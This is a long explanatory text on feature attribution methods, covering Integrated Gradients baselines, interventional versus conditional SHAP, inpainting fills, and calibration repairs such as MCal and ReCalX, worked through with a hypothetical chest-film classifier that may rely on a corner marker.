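Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero, and this matters even for the simplest model. Suppose the logit for "tumour" falls steadily by 2 as one pixel goes from black (0) to white (1), and the pixel is black on this film. The gradient is −2 everywhere, and the attribution depends only on the baseline:

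| Baseline | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black | (0 − 0) × (−2) | 0 |
| Mid-grey | (0 − 0.5) × (−2) | 1 |
| White | (0 − 1) × (−2) | 2 |

The dark pixel counts towards "tumour" in this model, but attribution with a black baseline can never show this. A white baseline has the same problem with the white marker. A blurred copy of the film does not solve the problem either, because blurring hardly changes the middle of a large flat area.

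In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They tested each map by adding pixels in order of attribution, then removing them in the same order. The score is the model's average confidence during insertion minus its average confidence during removal, so a higher score means that the top-ranked pixels matter more to the model. They also tested two variants that take a different path from the baseline to the image. Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the pixels with small gradients, and their own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, adds coarse structure before fine detail.

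| Method | Black baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For ordinary Integrated Gradients, replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image nearly doubled the score. For the spectral variant, black scored best and blur worst, so the best baseline for one method may not suit another. Scoring also involves removing pixels and filling them in, so some of the differences may come from how well each baseline matches that fill.

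Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examined the choice of baseline in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an article in the journal *Distill* in 2020. According to Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, they argued that different baselines encode different notions of what it means for a feature to be missing, which is a reason to use many baselines instead of one. Expected Gradients does this by averaging Integrated Gradients over baselines from a collection $P$, usually the training data:

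$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right].$$

If the pixel in the example above is black in half the training films and white in the other half, its attribution is 1, the average of 0 and 2. The blind spot now covers only pixels that have the same value in every baseline.

Averaging also changes what Expected Gradients explains, which becomes the difference between a film's score and the average baseline score. Take the first section's imaginary classifier, which gives 0.9 if either the marker or the tumour is present and 0.1 if neither is. Suppose the film being explained has both, as do half the baseline films, while the other half have neither. The marker and the tumour each get 0.4 against a baseline with neither and zero against a baseline with both. Including baselines that resemble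 the film therefore halves each attribution to 0.2. The two add up to 0.4, the difference between this film's score of 0.9 and the average baseline score of 0.5.

Vu and colleagues describe the same weakness in pathology, where random baselines from the slide's own class made the maps worse at telling the classes apart. For a slide with a tumour, they take the baseline from slides without one. Martino and Tschiatschek mention a similar result in particle physics, where Bardhan and colleagues got more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events than by using zeros. The engineer could likewise use healthy films without the marker as baselines.

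Expected Gradients has two drawbacks. Choosing baselines at random adds sampling noise, and the straight path from one film to another passes through blends of the two, which are unlike any film in the training data.

Martino and Tschiatschek avoid choosing a baseline image. Their method starts from the original image and changes it step by step, moving the model's predicted probabilities towards an even split between the classes, and adds up the gradients along the way. "No features" then means that the model has no preference between the classes. Whether an even split is neutral depends on the task. In a screening programme with one tumour per hundred films, a predicted probability of one half is a serious suspicion of cancer. An engineer could set the target to the true frequency instead. She would also have to check that the final image produces the target probabilities, because the attributions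 add up to the difference in the model's output between the original image and the final one, even if the final one misses the target.

### Values from other cases: the dispute over SHAP

Instead of inventing a fill, the engineer can take values from real data, and SHAP does so in two ways. Let $x_S$ be the features that stay and $X_{\bar S}$ random values for the rest. Interventional SHAP, which draws these values without regard to $x_S$, and conditional SHAP, which draws only values that go with $x_S$, use

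$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Statisticians call the first kind of draw marginal. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example of how much they can differ. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$, but in the data $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. The paper's numbers are shifted here so that both features have a mean of 0, and both equal 1 in the example input.

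| Features present | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The definitions differ only in the third row, where $x_2$ is fixed at 1 and $x_1$ is drawn at random. Interventional SHAP draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so the average output is 0. Conditional SHAP draws $x_1$ given $x_2 = 1$, so $x_1$ must be 1 and the output is 1. The attribution to $x_2$ is the average of how much the output changes when $x_2$ is added first and when it is added second. This is $\tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$ with interventional SHAP and $\tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5$ with conditional SHAP. The complete attributions to $(x_1, x_2)$ are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), respectively.

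Janzing and colleagues argue for (1, 0). They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers that enter the program. The numbers cause the program's output, however the features affect one another in the world. To find the effect of one number, the analyst should therefore set it by hand and draw the others from their usual joint distribution, as the interventional definition does. Conditional SHAP, by contrast, can give credit to a feature that the function never uses. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used independent draws as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues reply that the approximation was the right definition, and they warn other researchers against "improving" it.

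An attribution tool should take the replacement values for all the missing features from the same row of data, so that those values stay consistent with one another. Only the link between the missing features and the remaining ones has to break.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that breaking this link produces impossible inputs. A handwritten digit with some of its pixels taken from other digits looks like no digit at all. In the copy example, independent draws produce inputs with $x_1 = 1$ and some other value for $x_2$, which never occur. Many functions agree on all the real data and differ only on such inputs:

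| Model | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $6x_1 - 5x_2$ | (6, −5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

These models perform equally well on the training data, so chance may determine which one the engineer ends up with. When these tools rely on unrealistic inputs, a model's owner can also make them give misleading results.

Frye and colleagues tested the objection on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 readings each. In a normal point, the readings are all near 0 or all near 1. In the outliers, which make up one per cent of the points, the first five readings are near one value and the rest are near the other. A tree-based detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should rank its first five readings highest. Interventional SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when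 the readings had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer mistakes, though in this test the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data and could draw from it directly.

They attribute the errors to uncontrolled behaviour of the model on unfamiliar inputs. A simpler explanation is that the detector worked correctly. Mixing readings from a point near 0 with readings from a point near 1 creates a new outlier, which the detector flagged. Interventional SHAP therefore compared an outlier with other outliers, when the user wanted to compare it with normal points.

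Frye and colleagues also argue that a model's formula matters less than the information in its predictions. They compared two networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data, but one hardly responded to the entry for sex. Interventional SHAP gave sex no credit in that network, while conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly. The conditional values would better serve an auditor who wants to know whether predictions vary with sex, because a model can infer sex from other columns.

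In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues found that conditional SHAP for a single model agreed with how much accuracy each feature added, on average, when they trained a separate model on every subset of the features. The original model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained 1,024 further forests to cover every possible subset of the answers. They also prove that for an ideal model, the conditional value of a set of features is the probability of the label given those features.

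This agreement is also the main objection to conditional SHAP as a debugging tool, because the conditional values for an accurate model largely describe the data. The marker on the engineer's film predicts a tumour in her training data, so it would get credit even if her classifier ignored it. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that conditional values represent dependence on information, not on the inputs in the formula.

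Conditional values are also hard to compute. An analyst can look up matching rows in a table with ten yes-or-no columns, but with images or continuous measurements there may be no matching row. Frye and colleagues propose either using a generative model to produce plausible values for the missing features or training a second network to estimate the value function directly. Both methods add a second model's errors to the explanation.

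Interventional SHAP is the better choice for the engineer's question. She is worried about hospitals that put markers on healthy films or use no markers at all. Combinations that are impossible in her training data will be ordinary inputs there, and she needs to know what her classifier does with them. The objection about impossible inputs still applies to other combinations, such as half of one patient's lung joined to half of another's, so she should vary only the marker.

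A third definition uses knowledge about causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes attributing to each feature its total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features, and splitting that total into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose radiologists add the marker whenever they find a tumour, and the classifier uses only the marker. Making the tumour present would also make the marker present, so each gets half the credit, but the tumour's half is entirely indirect. The totals alone would mislead the engineer into thinking that the classifier looks at the tumour itself, and the split would show her that it does not. To calculate the split, she has to know which features cause which.

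### Generated content

For images, the closest thing to a conditional draw is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with content that fits its surroundings. The result looks natural and usually has no visible edges. However, the surroundings may contain enough information for the generative model to reconstruct what was removed.

Picard and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, where a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the tool removes part of the snow, the generative model fills the snow back in, and the prediction does not change. If the tool removes the dog, the generative model fills the space with more snow. The tool therefore gives the snow little or no credit, although the classifier uses nothing else. In another example, Picard and colleagues removed two very different sets of pixels from the same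 picture, one scattered at random and one more structured, and the generative model reconstructed much the same content both times.

The same error can occur with the marker. An inpainting model trained on the hospital's own films has been trained on tumour films with markers in the corners, so when the engineer removes the marker and leaves the tumour visible, the model may paint a new marker. Occlusion would then make the marker seem unimportant.

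The copy example shows how much the scores depend on parts of the tool other than the fill. A perfect conditional fill can restore $x_1$ from $x_2$ and $x_2$ from $x_1$, so occlusion gives both features zero. Conditional SHAP, with the same fill, gives each of them 0.5 because it also counts the runs in which both are missing. Neither tool shows that the function uses only $x_1$.

The engineer can reduce the problem by using an inpainting model trained only on films without markers, or only on healthy tissue if she wants to remove the tumour. The model cannot easily paint something absent from its training data. She should still check a sample of the filled films, since a person can spot a repainted marker at once.

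### The trade-off between removal and realism

Blur and inpainting keep the image looking natural but leave some of the removed information behind, while noise and flat colours remove more but produce images unlike those the model was trained on. Picard and colleagues measured both effects for eleven fills, including flat colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled wave patterns. They were studying how to score attribution methods, whose rankings can change with the fill, but the same choice arises in tools that remove features.

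The measure of removal was how far the logits fell as the fill covered more of the image. The measure of realism was the distance, in the network's internal features, from the altered image to the nearest training image. None of the existing fills did well on both. The more information a fill removed, the further it pushed the image from the training data.

They conclude that a good fill should depend on the model, since networks differ in what they treat as empty, but not on the image, since content from the image lets information back in. Their own fill is an image calculated to leave the network with nothing to work on. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a phase, which sets the position of the wave. Picard and colleagues fix the strengths $r$ at the average for the dataset, so that the image has roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail found in photographs.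 They then search for the phases $\varphi$ that bring the network's second-to-last layer closest to zero:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to the second-to-last layer. If that layer outputs only zeros, the logits equal the final layer's bias terms. The resulting images looked very different across nine ImageNet models.

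This fill did better than the existing ones on both measures together, but that is partly by design. The logits depend directly on the layer that the search sets to zero, and Picard and colleagues point out that zero activations limit the measured distance from the training data. They also acknowledge that the search may not find the best solution, and it requires access to the inside of the network.

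The search makes the complete image neutral, but an attribution tool pastes pieces of it into a photograph. A piece may not be neutral by itself, and it creates edges where it meets the photograph. The engineer should therefore test this fill on empty background, in the same way as a grey square.

### Which fill to use

The choice of replacement depends first on what the user wants to know, then on the kind of data. The table covers images and tabular data, but words and network activations need different replacements.

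| What the user wants to know | Data | Replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model itself use this column? | Table | Values from other rows, drawn independently | Impossible combinations |
| Do the predictions reflect this information, even through other columns? | Table | Values that fit the remaining columns | Credit for columns the model ignores |
| Does the model rely on this object? | Image | Realistic content without the object | The object, or a clue to it, comes back |
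| Does the model need fine detail? | Image | Blur | Large shapes and colours remain |
| Which pixels separate this image from a given group? | Image | Integrated Gradients averaged over real images from that group | Blended images along the path |

A flat colour is still useful for a quick first look, provided the model passed the checks in the last section with that colour. If two colours give clearly different maps, the engineer should switch to a more realistic fill before interpreting either map. She should state the fill alongside any map she reports, since readers cannot tell from the picture what replaced the removed feature.

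The best fill depends on the feature being removed. If a marker sits on the plain black border of a chest X-ray, covering it with black produces an ordinary X-ray without a marker, so black is the best fill there. A black square over a tumour would leave a hole in the lung, so the analyst needs to fill that area with healthy tissue, from a generative model or a similar patient. She can then compare the original with versions that lack only the marker, only the tumour, or both. Occlusion never tests the version that lacks both.

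## Adapting the model, or its output, to missing features

Any value that replaces a missing feature also affects the model's output. An engineer can instead change how the model handles missing features. Some networks can skip missing input patches, others can be trained to handle them, and a small correction fitted to a model's outputs can undo part of the shift that missing features cause. These methods require different levels of access to the model, and some of them explain a modified model rather than the one in use.

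### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes where the patch was. From then on it works with a set of tokens instead of a grid. Each attention layer updates token $i$ with a weighted average of the information $v_j$ from the tokens in the set $S$:

$$\sum_{j \in S} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \in S} e^{s_{il}}},$$

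where $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The formula works for a set of any size. To remove a patch, the software deletes its token before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, and the weights still add up to one. Software that processes several images at once adds dummy tokens to the shorter sets and gives them a weight of zero. This is called attention masking, and it should produce the same output as deleting the tokens.

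Jain and colleagues compared the vision transformer ViT-S (22 million parameters) with ResNet-50 (26 million). Unlike ResNet-50, ViT-S still spread its predictions about evenly over the classes when a random half of the patches were removed. ViT-S also tended to keep its original prediction with large parts of the image missing. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as a sea slug for a flatworm. Deleting the tokens disturbed ViT-S even less than blacking out the patches.

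The top-k ablation test, which removes the highest-ranked patches first, suggests that ViT-S's stable predictions are not explained by the network ignoring most of the image. On ResNet-50, four rankings had been indistinguishable. On ViT-S, removing patches in the order of the network's own LIME ranking changed the predictions fastest, followed by the ranking from a second ViT-S trained from a different random start. Using the ResNet-50 ranking or a random ranking changed few predictions.

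Token deletion can only remove whole patches. If the marker on the engineer's film overlaps four patches, removing it means deleting all four, along with anything else in them. Tools that fade a patch out gradually cannot use the method, such as Integrated Gradients and methods that follow gradients to search for the smallest informative mask.

### A counterpart for convolutional networks

A convolutional network needs a complete grid, but Balasubramanian and Feizi found a way to keep most of the hole out of the calculation. Their method, layer masking, carries a mask $m$ through the network along with the image. Each layer $g$ becomes

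$$(x, m) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(g(\mathrm{Pad}(x, m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}(m)\bigr).$$

The padding step extends the visible part of the image into the hole. Each missing pixel at the edge gets the average of its visible neighbours, and the software repeats this until the strip of filled pixels is as wide as the layer's filter. The second part updates the mask, counting an output cell as present if the filter covered at least one visible pixel. Near the end, where the network averages over the whole grid, the software divides by the share of cells that are present so that a large hole does not make the average too small.

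The padding matters because many filters respond to edges. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel from the one to its right. If a row has the values 4, 4, missing, missing, and zeros replace the missing pixels, the outputs are 0, −4, 0, and the network detects an edge that was not in the image. With padding, the row becomes 4, 4, 4, 4 and all the outputs are 0.

With layer masking, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70 per cent on ImageNet when up to half the patches were missing, without retraining. DeiT, a vision transformer, was more robust. The method works on individual pixels, so the engineer could mask exactly the marker, but she would need a masked version of every type of layer in her network. The padding is also a kind of fill, made from the surroundings. The visible area grows a little at each layer, so a small hole closes completely in the deeper layers, and the network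 then processes it much like a smooth continuation of the background.

### Training with half the patches missing

If black squares distort a network's predictions because it wasn't trained on them, training on images with black squares should help. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of each training image's patches blacked out and left the other settings unchanged. Removing patches then changed the network's predictions far less. The top-k test could also distinguish the four rankings, and the network's own LIME ranking came first. The same retraining hardly changed ViT-S, which suggests that missing tokens had not been distorting its predictions much.

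Training took about 20 hours on four V100 graphics processors. It also requires the labelled data and the original training procedure, which a hospital that bought its classifier will rarely have.

Training has to remove features in the same way the attribution tool does. In the audio experiments described earlier, training with zeros helped with zero fill but hardly at all with mean or noise fill. The shape of the mask matters too. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that training on masked images does not stop a network from using the mask's outline as a clue. They add that training for many different mask shapes may not be feasible.

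### Correcting the logits with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network as it is and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the list of logits $z$ that the model produces for an ablated input and replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

For $m$ classes, $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers, so there are $m^2 + m$ parameters to fit, or six for a two-class scan classifier with two logits.

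To fit them, the engineer collects pairs of clean and ablated films. Let $\hat y$ be the class the model predicts for the clean film and $z'$ the logits for the ablated one. With $u = Wz' + b$, MCal minimises the average cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(W, b) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sum_k e^{u_k} - u_{\hat y}\Bigr],$$

which is small when the corrected logits favour the clean prediction. Because the model's own predictions serve as targets, the films do not need labels.

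The loss is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This holds because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex in $u$, the second term is linear in $u$, and $u$ depends linearly on $W$ and $b$. Sridhar and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the fitting always converges to the same solution. Adding the same number to every entry of $b$ changes no probability, so the best parameters are not unique. And if some $W$ and $b$ classify every ablated example correctly, the loss keeps falling as $W$ grows, so no best $W$ exists. With many classes and few films there is also a risk of overfitting, for which they suggest penalizing large parameters or using a diagonal $W$.

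Since the shift depends on how much of the input is missing, they recommend a separate calibrator for each ablation rate. They used sixteen rates for images, from 0 to 15/16, and ten for text and tables, from 0 to 9/10. A new input goes to the calibrator with the nearest rate. In their test of training-set sizes, each calibrator took five seconds or less to fit on a machine with powerful graphics processors.

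They compared MCal with the other repairs on eight medical datasets, again using a vision transformer, Llama and XGBoost. The table gives the KL divergence of the predicted classes, where zero means no shift. "Built-in masking" means attention masking for the two transformers and native handling of missing values for XGBoost.

| Data | Unmodified | Other replacement | Retrained | Built-in masking | MCal |
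|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI (brain scans) | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient data) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
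| Breast Cancer (patient data) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (fetal monitoring) | 0.106 | 0.0702 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

In Sridhar and colleagues' comparison, MCal has the lowest figure on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining does better. Part of this lead comes from using a separate calibrator for each rate, while the retrained models had to cover all rates. A single calibrator for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

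The KL divergence also favours MCal, because it measures only how closely the class frequencies match, and MCal comes close to matching them by design. When the fit is complete, the loss no longer changes with $b$, which happens only if the average corrected probability of each class equals that class's share of the clean predictions. The accuracy results are more informative because they depend on whether each film gets the right class. Sridhar and colleagues report that calibration kept or improved accuracy at nearly all ablation rates on the three datasets they plotted.

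Small differences in the table may mean little. The first two columns differ by 0.036 on CTG, even though for tabular data both describe replacing values with the feature's average.

### Conflicting results for built-in masking

In the ImageNet experiments, deleting tokens nearly eliminated the shift. On the medical images, attention masking reduced it only slightly for X-rays and breast tissue and increased it for brain scans. Since the two techniques should be equivalent, the different results probably come from the data, the models or how the studies measured the shift.

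Lost evidence could account for some of the KL divergence. The section on measurement described a faultless classifier for films, half of which show a tumour confined to one of 16 patches. Its KL divergence, averaged over the same sixteen ablation rates, is about 0.17, so the 0.14 for masked brain scans need not indicate any bias. This comparison doesn't extend to photographs, because an ImageNet object usually fills many patches and ImageNet has no class for "nothing found".

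The retrained model's result suggests that this is not the full explanation. The model reached 0.0007 on the brain scans, which would be hard if the ablated scans often contained no evidence. The visible parts must usually have contained information that separates the classes, and attention masking did not let the original network use it.

The training images may also affect how a network responds to deleted tokens. Jain and colleagues trained on random crops, so their networks had often classified objects with parts missing. A medical classifier trained only on complete scans gets less training on partial objects. Nobody has tested this explanation, so the engineer can't assume that token deletion is neutral in her own classifier. She can check by deleting tokens that cover only empty background and seeing whether the log-odds change.

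XGBoost is a clearer example of a model that accepts missing values but can handle them poorly. Every split in its decision trees has a default branch for missing values. On the Breast Cancer and CTG data, using those defaults more than doubled the shift compared with filling in column averages. This is probably because training gives no basis for choosing a default branch when the training data has few or no missing values.

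### What calibration does to the ranking

Restoring the class frequencies does not necessarily correct the attribution map. In the earlier film, the tumour, the tissue beside it and an empty corner had attributions of 2.1, 0.8 and 2.2. The corner ranked highest only because filling it with black had a large effect.

Suppose the classifier outputs a single number, the log-odds of a tumour. MCal can only multiply this number and add a constant. A single calibrator for all rates multiplies every attribution by the same factor, so the corner stays first. With one calibrator per rate, the added constant can grow with the number of filled patches. In the example, the fill lowers the log-odds by an average of 0.87 per patch. If the calibrators add this back, the attributions become 1.23, −0.07 and 1.33, and the corner still ranks first. The calibrators receive the log-odds and the number of missing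 patches, but not which patches are missing.

For occlusion, this holds for any model with a single log-odds output. All the films with one patch covered go through the same calibrator, which can only preserve or reverse the order of their log-odds.

MCal can do better with more classes, because the fill may also affect the other logits. A high "crossword" logit on a photograph of a flatworm is a sign of black squares, and $W$ can use it to correct the remaining classes. Sridhar and colleagues give examples from a four-class brain scan task in which LIME assigned less importance to the border of the scan after calibration. The engineer wants this kind of correction, but her two-class model may not allow it.

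They also tested whether the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest could preserve the model's confidence in its original prediction when all the other patches were missing. On the brain scans, rankings from the calibrated model preserved it better. However, MCal is designed to restore the original prediction on ablated inputs, so the calibrated model would probably keep more of its confidence even if the ranking were mediocre.

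### When the evidence is really gone

MCal uses the clean prediction as its target even when the mask covers the whole tumour. The effect depends on the logits, although the target looks like an instruction to predict "tumour" without evidence.

Suppose 50 of 100 films have a tumour in a single patch, and the tool fills half the patches. This hides the tumour in 25 films, so 75 films show no tumour. If the model gives those 75 films identical logits, the calibrator has to give them identical probabilities, and the loss is lowest when the probability of a tumour is 25/75, or one third. This is a reasonable estimate of what the model would have predicted from the complete film. Calibration does not hide the lost evidence, but the attribution now measures the difference between seeing the tumour and not knowing whether there is one. Without calibration, the attribution for the same model would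 have compared a tumour with a healthy film.

Conditional SHAP makes a similar comparison and can credit features that the model ignores. MCal is less prone to this because it works only from the logits, so a marker with no effect on them gets no credit. A marker with a faint effect is more of a problem. Suppose it raises the log-odds by 0.1, too little to matter in practice on complete films. When most of the film is missing, the marker may be the only remaining clue to the clean prediction, in which case the fitting will multiply the log-odds by a large factor. The map would then show a bright marker although the deployed classifier barely responds to it.

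After fitting, the engineer can test for both problems by covering the entire tumour on films where she knows its outline and checking whether the calibrated model still predicts "tumour". If it does, something else in the film is producing the answer. She can also fit the calibrators only with masks that leave the tumour visible, so that restoring the clean prediction is the right goal.

### Correcting confidence without changing the prediction

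A model can keep its prediction on a masked film and still be far too confident in it. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) addresses this overconfidence. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70 per cent of the films it scores at 0.7 have a tumour.

Their method, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

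$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. ReCalX uses the true labels to fit a separate temperature for each range of ablation rates. The experiments used 200 labelled examples from each dataset, with ten random masks per example in each range.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with patches set to zero, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error at any ablation rate from 0.418 to 0.013, while a single temperature fitted on clean images reduced it to 0.181. For a vision transformer, the single temperature increased the error from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.008. ResNet-50 was worst calibrated when little of the image was missing, but most of the other image models became less well calibrated as more was removed.

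Decker and colleagues show exactly how this error enters the scores when a tool tracks the loss over a whole dataset. If $v(S)$ is the reduction in loss from making the features in $S$ visible, then

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term is the distance between the true class frequencies $P_Y$ and the model's output $f_\emptyset$ when every feature is missing. The second is the information that the output $f_S$ contains about the label $Y$, and the third is the calibration error. If the first term is zero and a column supplies 0.30 nats of information, but the masked model has a calibration error of 0.25, the column gets credit for only 0.05.

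The result for explanations of single predictions is weaker. It bounds the average squared error of the attributions by twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$, with probability $1-\delta$. At 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error cannot exceed 4, and the bound adds no information at this confidence level.

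The experiments are more convincing. ReCalX made LIME and KernelSHAP maps less sensitive to tiny changes in the image. On an electricity dataset, retraining without the three top-ranked features increased the loss by 33 per cent with ReCalX's ranking and by 24 per cent with the original ranking.

Decker and colleagues chose temperatures because they keep the classes in the same order and so cannot change which answer the model ranks first. This is also the method's main limit, since no temperature can bring an all-black film that scores 0.9 for "tumour" below 0.5. For the same reason, a temperature should leave the KL divergence in the table above unchanged, yet Sridhar and colleagues report that temperature scaling raised it from 0.189 to 0.781 on MedMCQA. That increase is impossible under their definitions, which is another reason not to rely on single cells of that comparison.

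### Which model the map explains

A map made with a retrained network describes the retrained network. Balasubramanian and Feizi, like Jain and colleagues, call such a network a surrogate and warn that findings about it may not apply to the original. The top-k results support the warning, since a ranking from another network suited the original less well than the original's own ranking, even when the two networks differed only in their random initialization.

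Training with missing patches could make the engineer's new network depend on the corner marker more than the old one did. When the tumour is removed from a film that is still labelled "tumour", the marker becomes the best remaining clue. If she retrains, the safest course is to deploy the retrained network after checking its accuracy on complete films and on films without markers. The objection then no longer applies, because the map describes the same model the hospital uses.

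Token deletion and layer masking avoid the problem on complete films, where they leave the deployed model's output unchanged. They change only how the model handles incomplete films.

Calibration leaves the network's weights unchanged, but the corrected output is no longer what the hospital sees. MCal can alter the output even for a complete film. Its target is the predicted class, regardless of the model's confidence, so the calibrator for an ablation rate of zero can lower its loss by pushing every probability towards 0 or 1. A film the deployed model scores at 0.7 may then score 0.99. Using the model's probabilities for the complete film as targets would avoid this and keep the loss convex. ReCalX can also change the confidence on a complete film, but never the predicted class. With either method, the engineer should make one map with the correction and one without, and treat any difference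 as an effect of the correction until she has checked it on the original model.

### Choosing a repair by access

| What the engineer has | Repair | Main cost | Model the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code of a vision transformer | Delete tokens | A small change to the code | The deployed model |
| Weights and code of a convolutional network | Layer masking | A masked version of each type of layer | The deployed model |
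| Weights, training data and labels | Train with missing patches | A new training run | The retrained model |
| Logits and unlabelled films | MCal | Clean and masked runs, then a quick fit | The deployed model plus a correction |
| Logits and a few hundred labelled films | ReCalX | Masked runs, then a quick fit | The deployed model with adjusted confidence |
| Predicted classes only | A better fill | More masks per film | The deployed model |

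With access to the weights, she should try token deletion or layer masking first, because neither changes the model's behaviour on complete films. Retraining makes sense if the hospital plans to replace the classifier anyway.

When only the model's logits are available, the choice of method depends on the fault measured. If masking changes the predicted class too often, MCal is the relevant method. If the class is stable but the confidence is wrong, ReCalX is enough and carries less risk. Neither method works with commercial models that do not return logits.

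If a model returns only the predicted class, correcting its output does little. For each class the model predicts on masked films, she could count how often the clean prediction was "tumour" and use that frequency as the score. Suppose the frequency is 90 per cent for masked films that the model calls "tumour" and 30 per cent for those it calls "healthy". Scores of 1 and 0 then become 0.9 and 0.3, so every LIME coefficient shrinks to 60 per cent of its size and the ranking stays the same. She would do better to look for a fill that the model barely reacts to.

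## Checking that a gradient map depends on the model

If the engineer has the classifier's weights, she can also use gradient tools. They remove nothing from the film, so most need no fill, but they can distort a diagnosis in other ways. Some gradient maps hardly change when a researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers, so these maps can't show her what the classifier learned.

### Flat and noisy gradients

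On the engineer's film, saturation made both gradients zero, but Integrated Gradients still assigned nonzero attributions to the marker and the tumour. The same happens with $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, where the gradient is 0 but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$.

In a real network, the flat part is rarely perfectly flat. Suppose the function also has a ripple, $0.01\sin(100x)$. The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, but its slope swings between −1 and 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is now 0.49, and a tiny change in $x$ could make it negative. Integrated Gradients gives 0.99, because the ripple's positive and negative slopes nearly cancel along the path.

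With many pixels, the noise cancels less completely. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, followed the path from a black picture to the actual image for 100 ImageNet photographs. The output was flat at first, then changed quickly, then levelled off, and the gradients were noisier in the flat parts. Their method squares the gradients $g_i$ and turns them into weights,

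$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

and then uses the weights to divide each change in output among the pixels. They report that small changes to the image disturb their maps about 47 times less, on average, than those of the next-best method. Some of this stability may come from paying less attention to the model. A pixel with a gradient of zero still gets a positive weight. If one of two pixels has a gradient of 1 along the whole path and the other a gradient of 0, then with $\tau = 3$, the value they recommend, the pixel that the model ignores gets 42 per cent of the credit.

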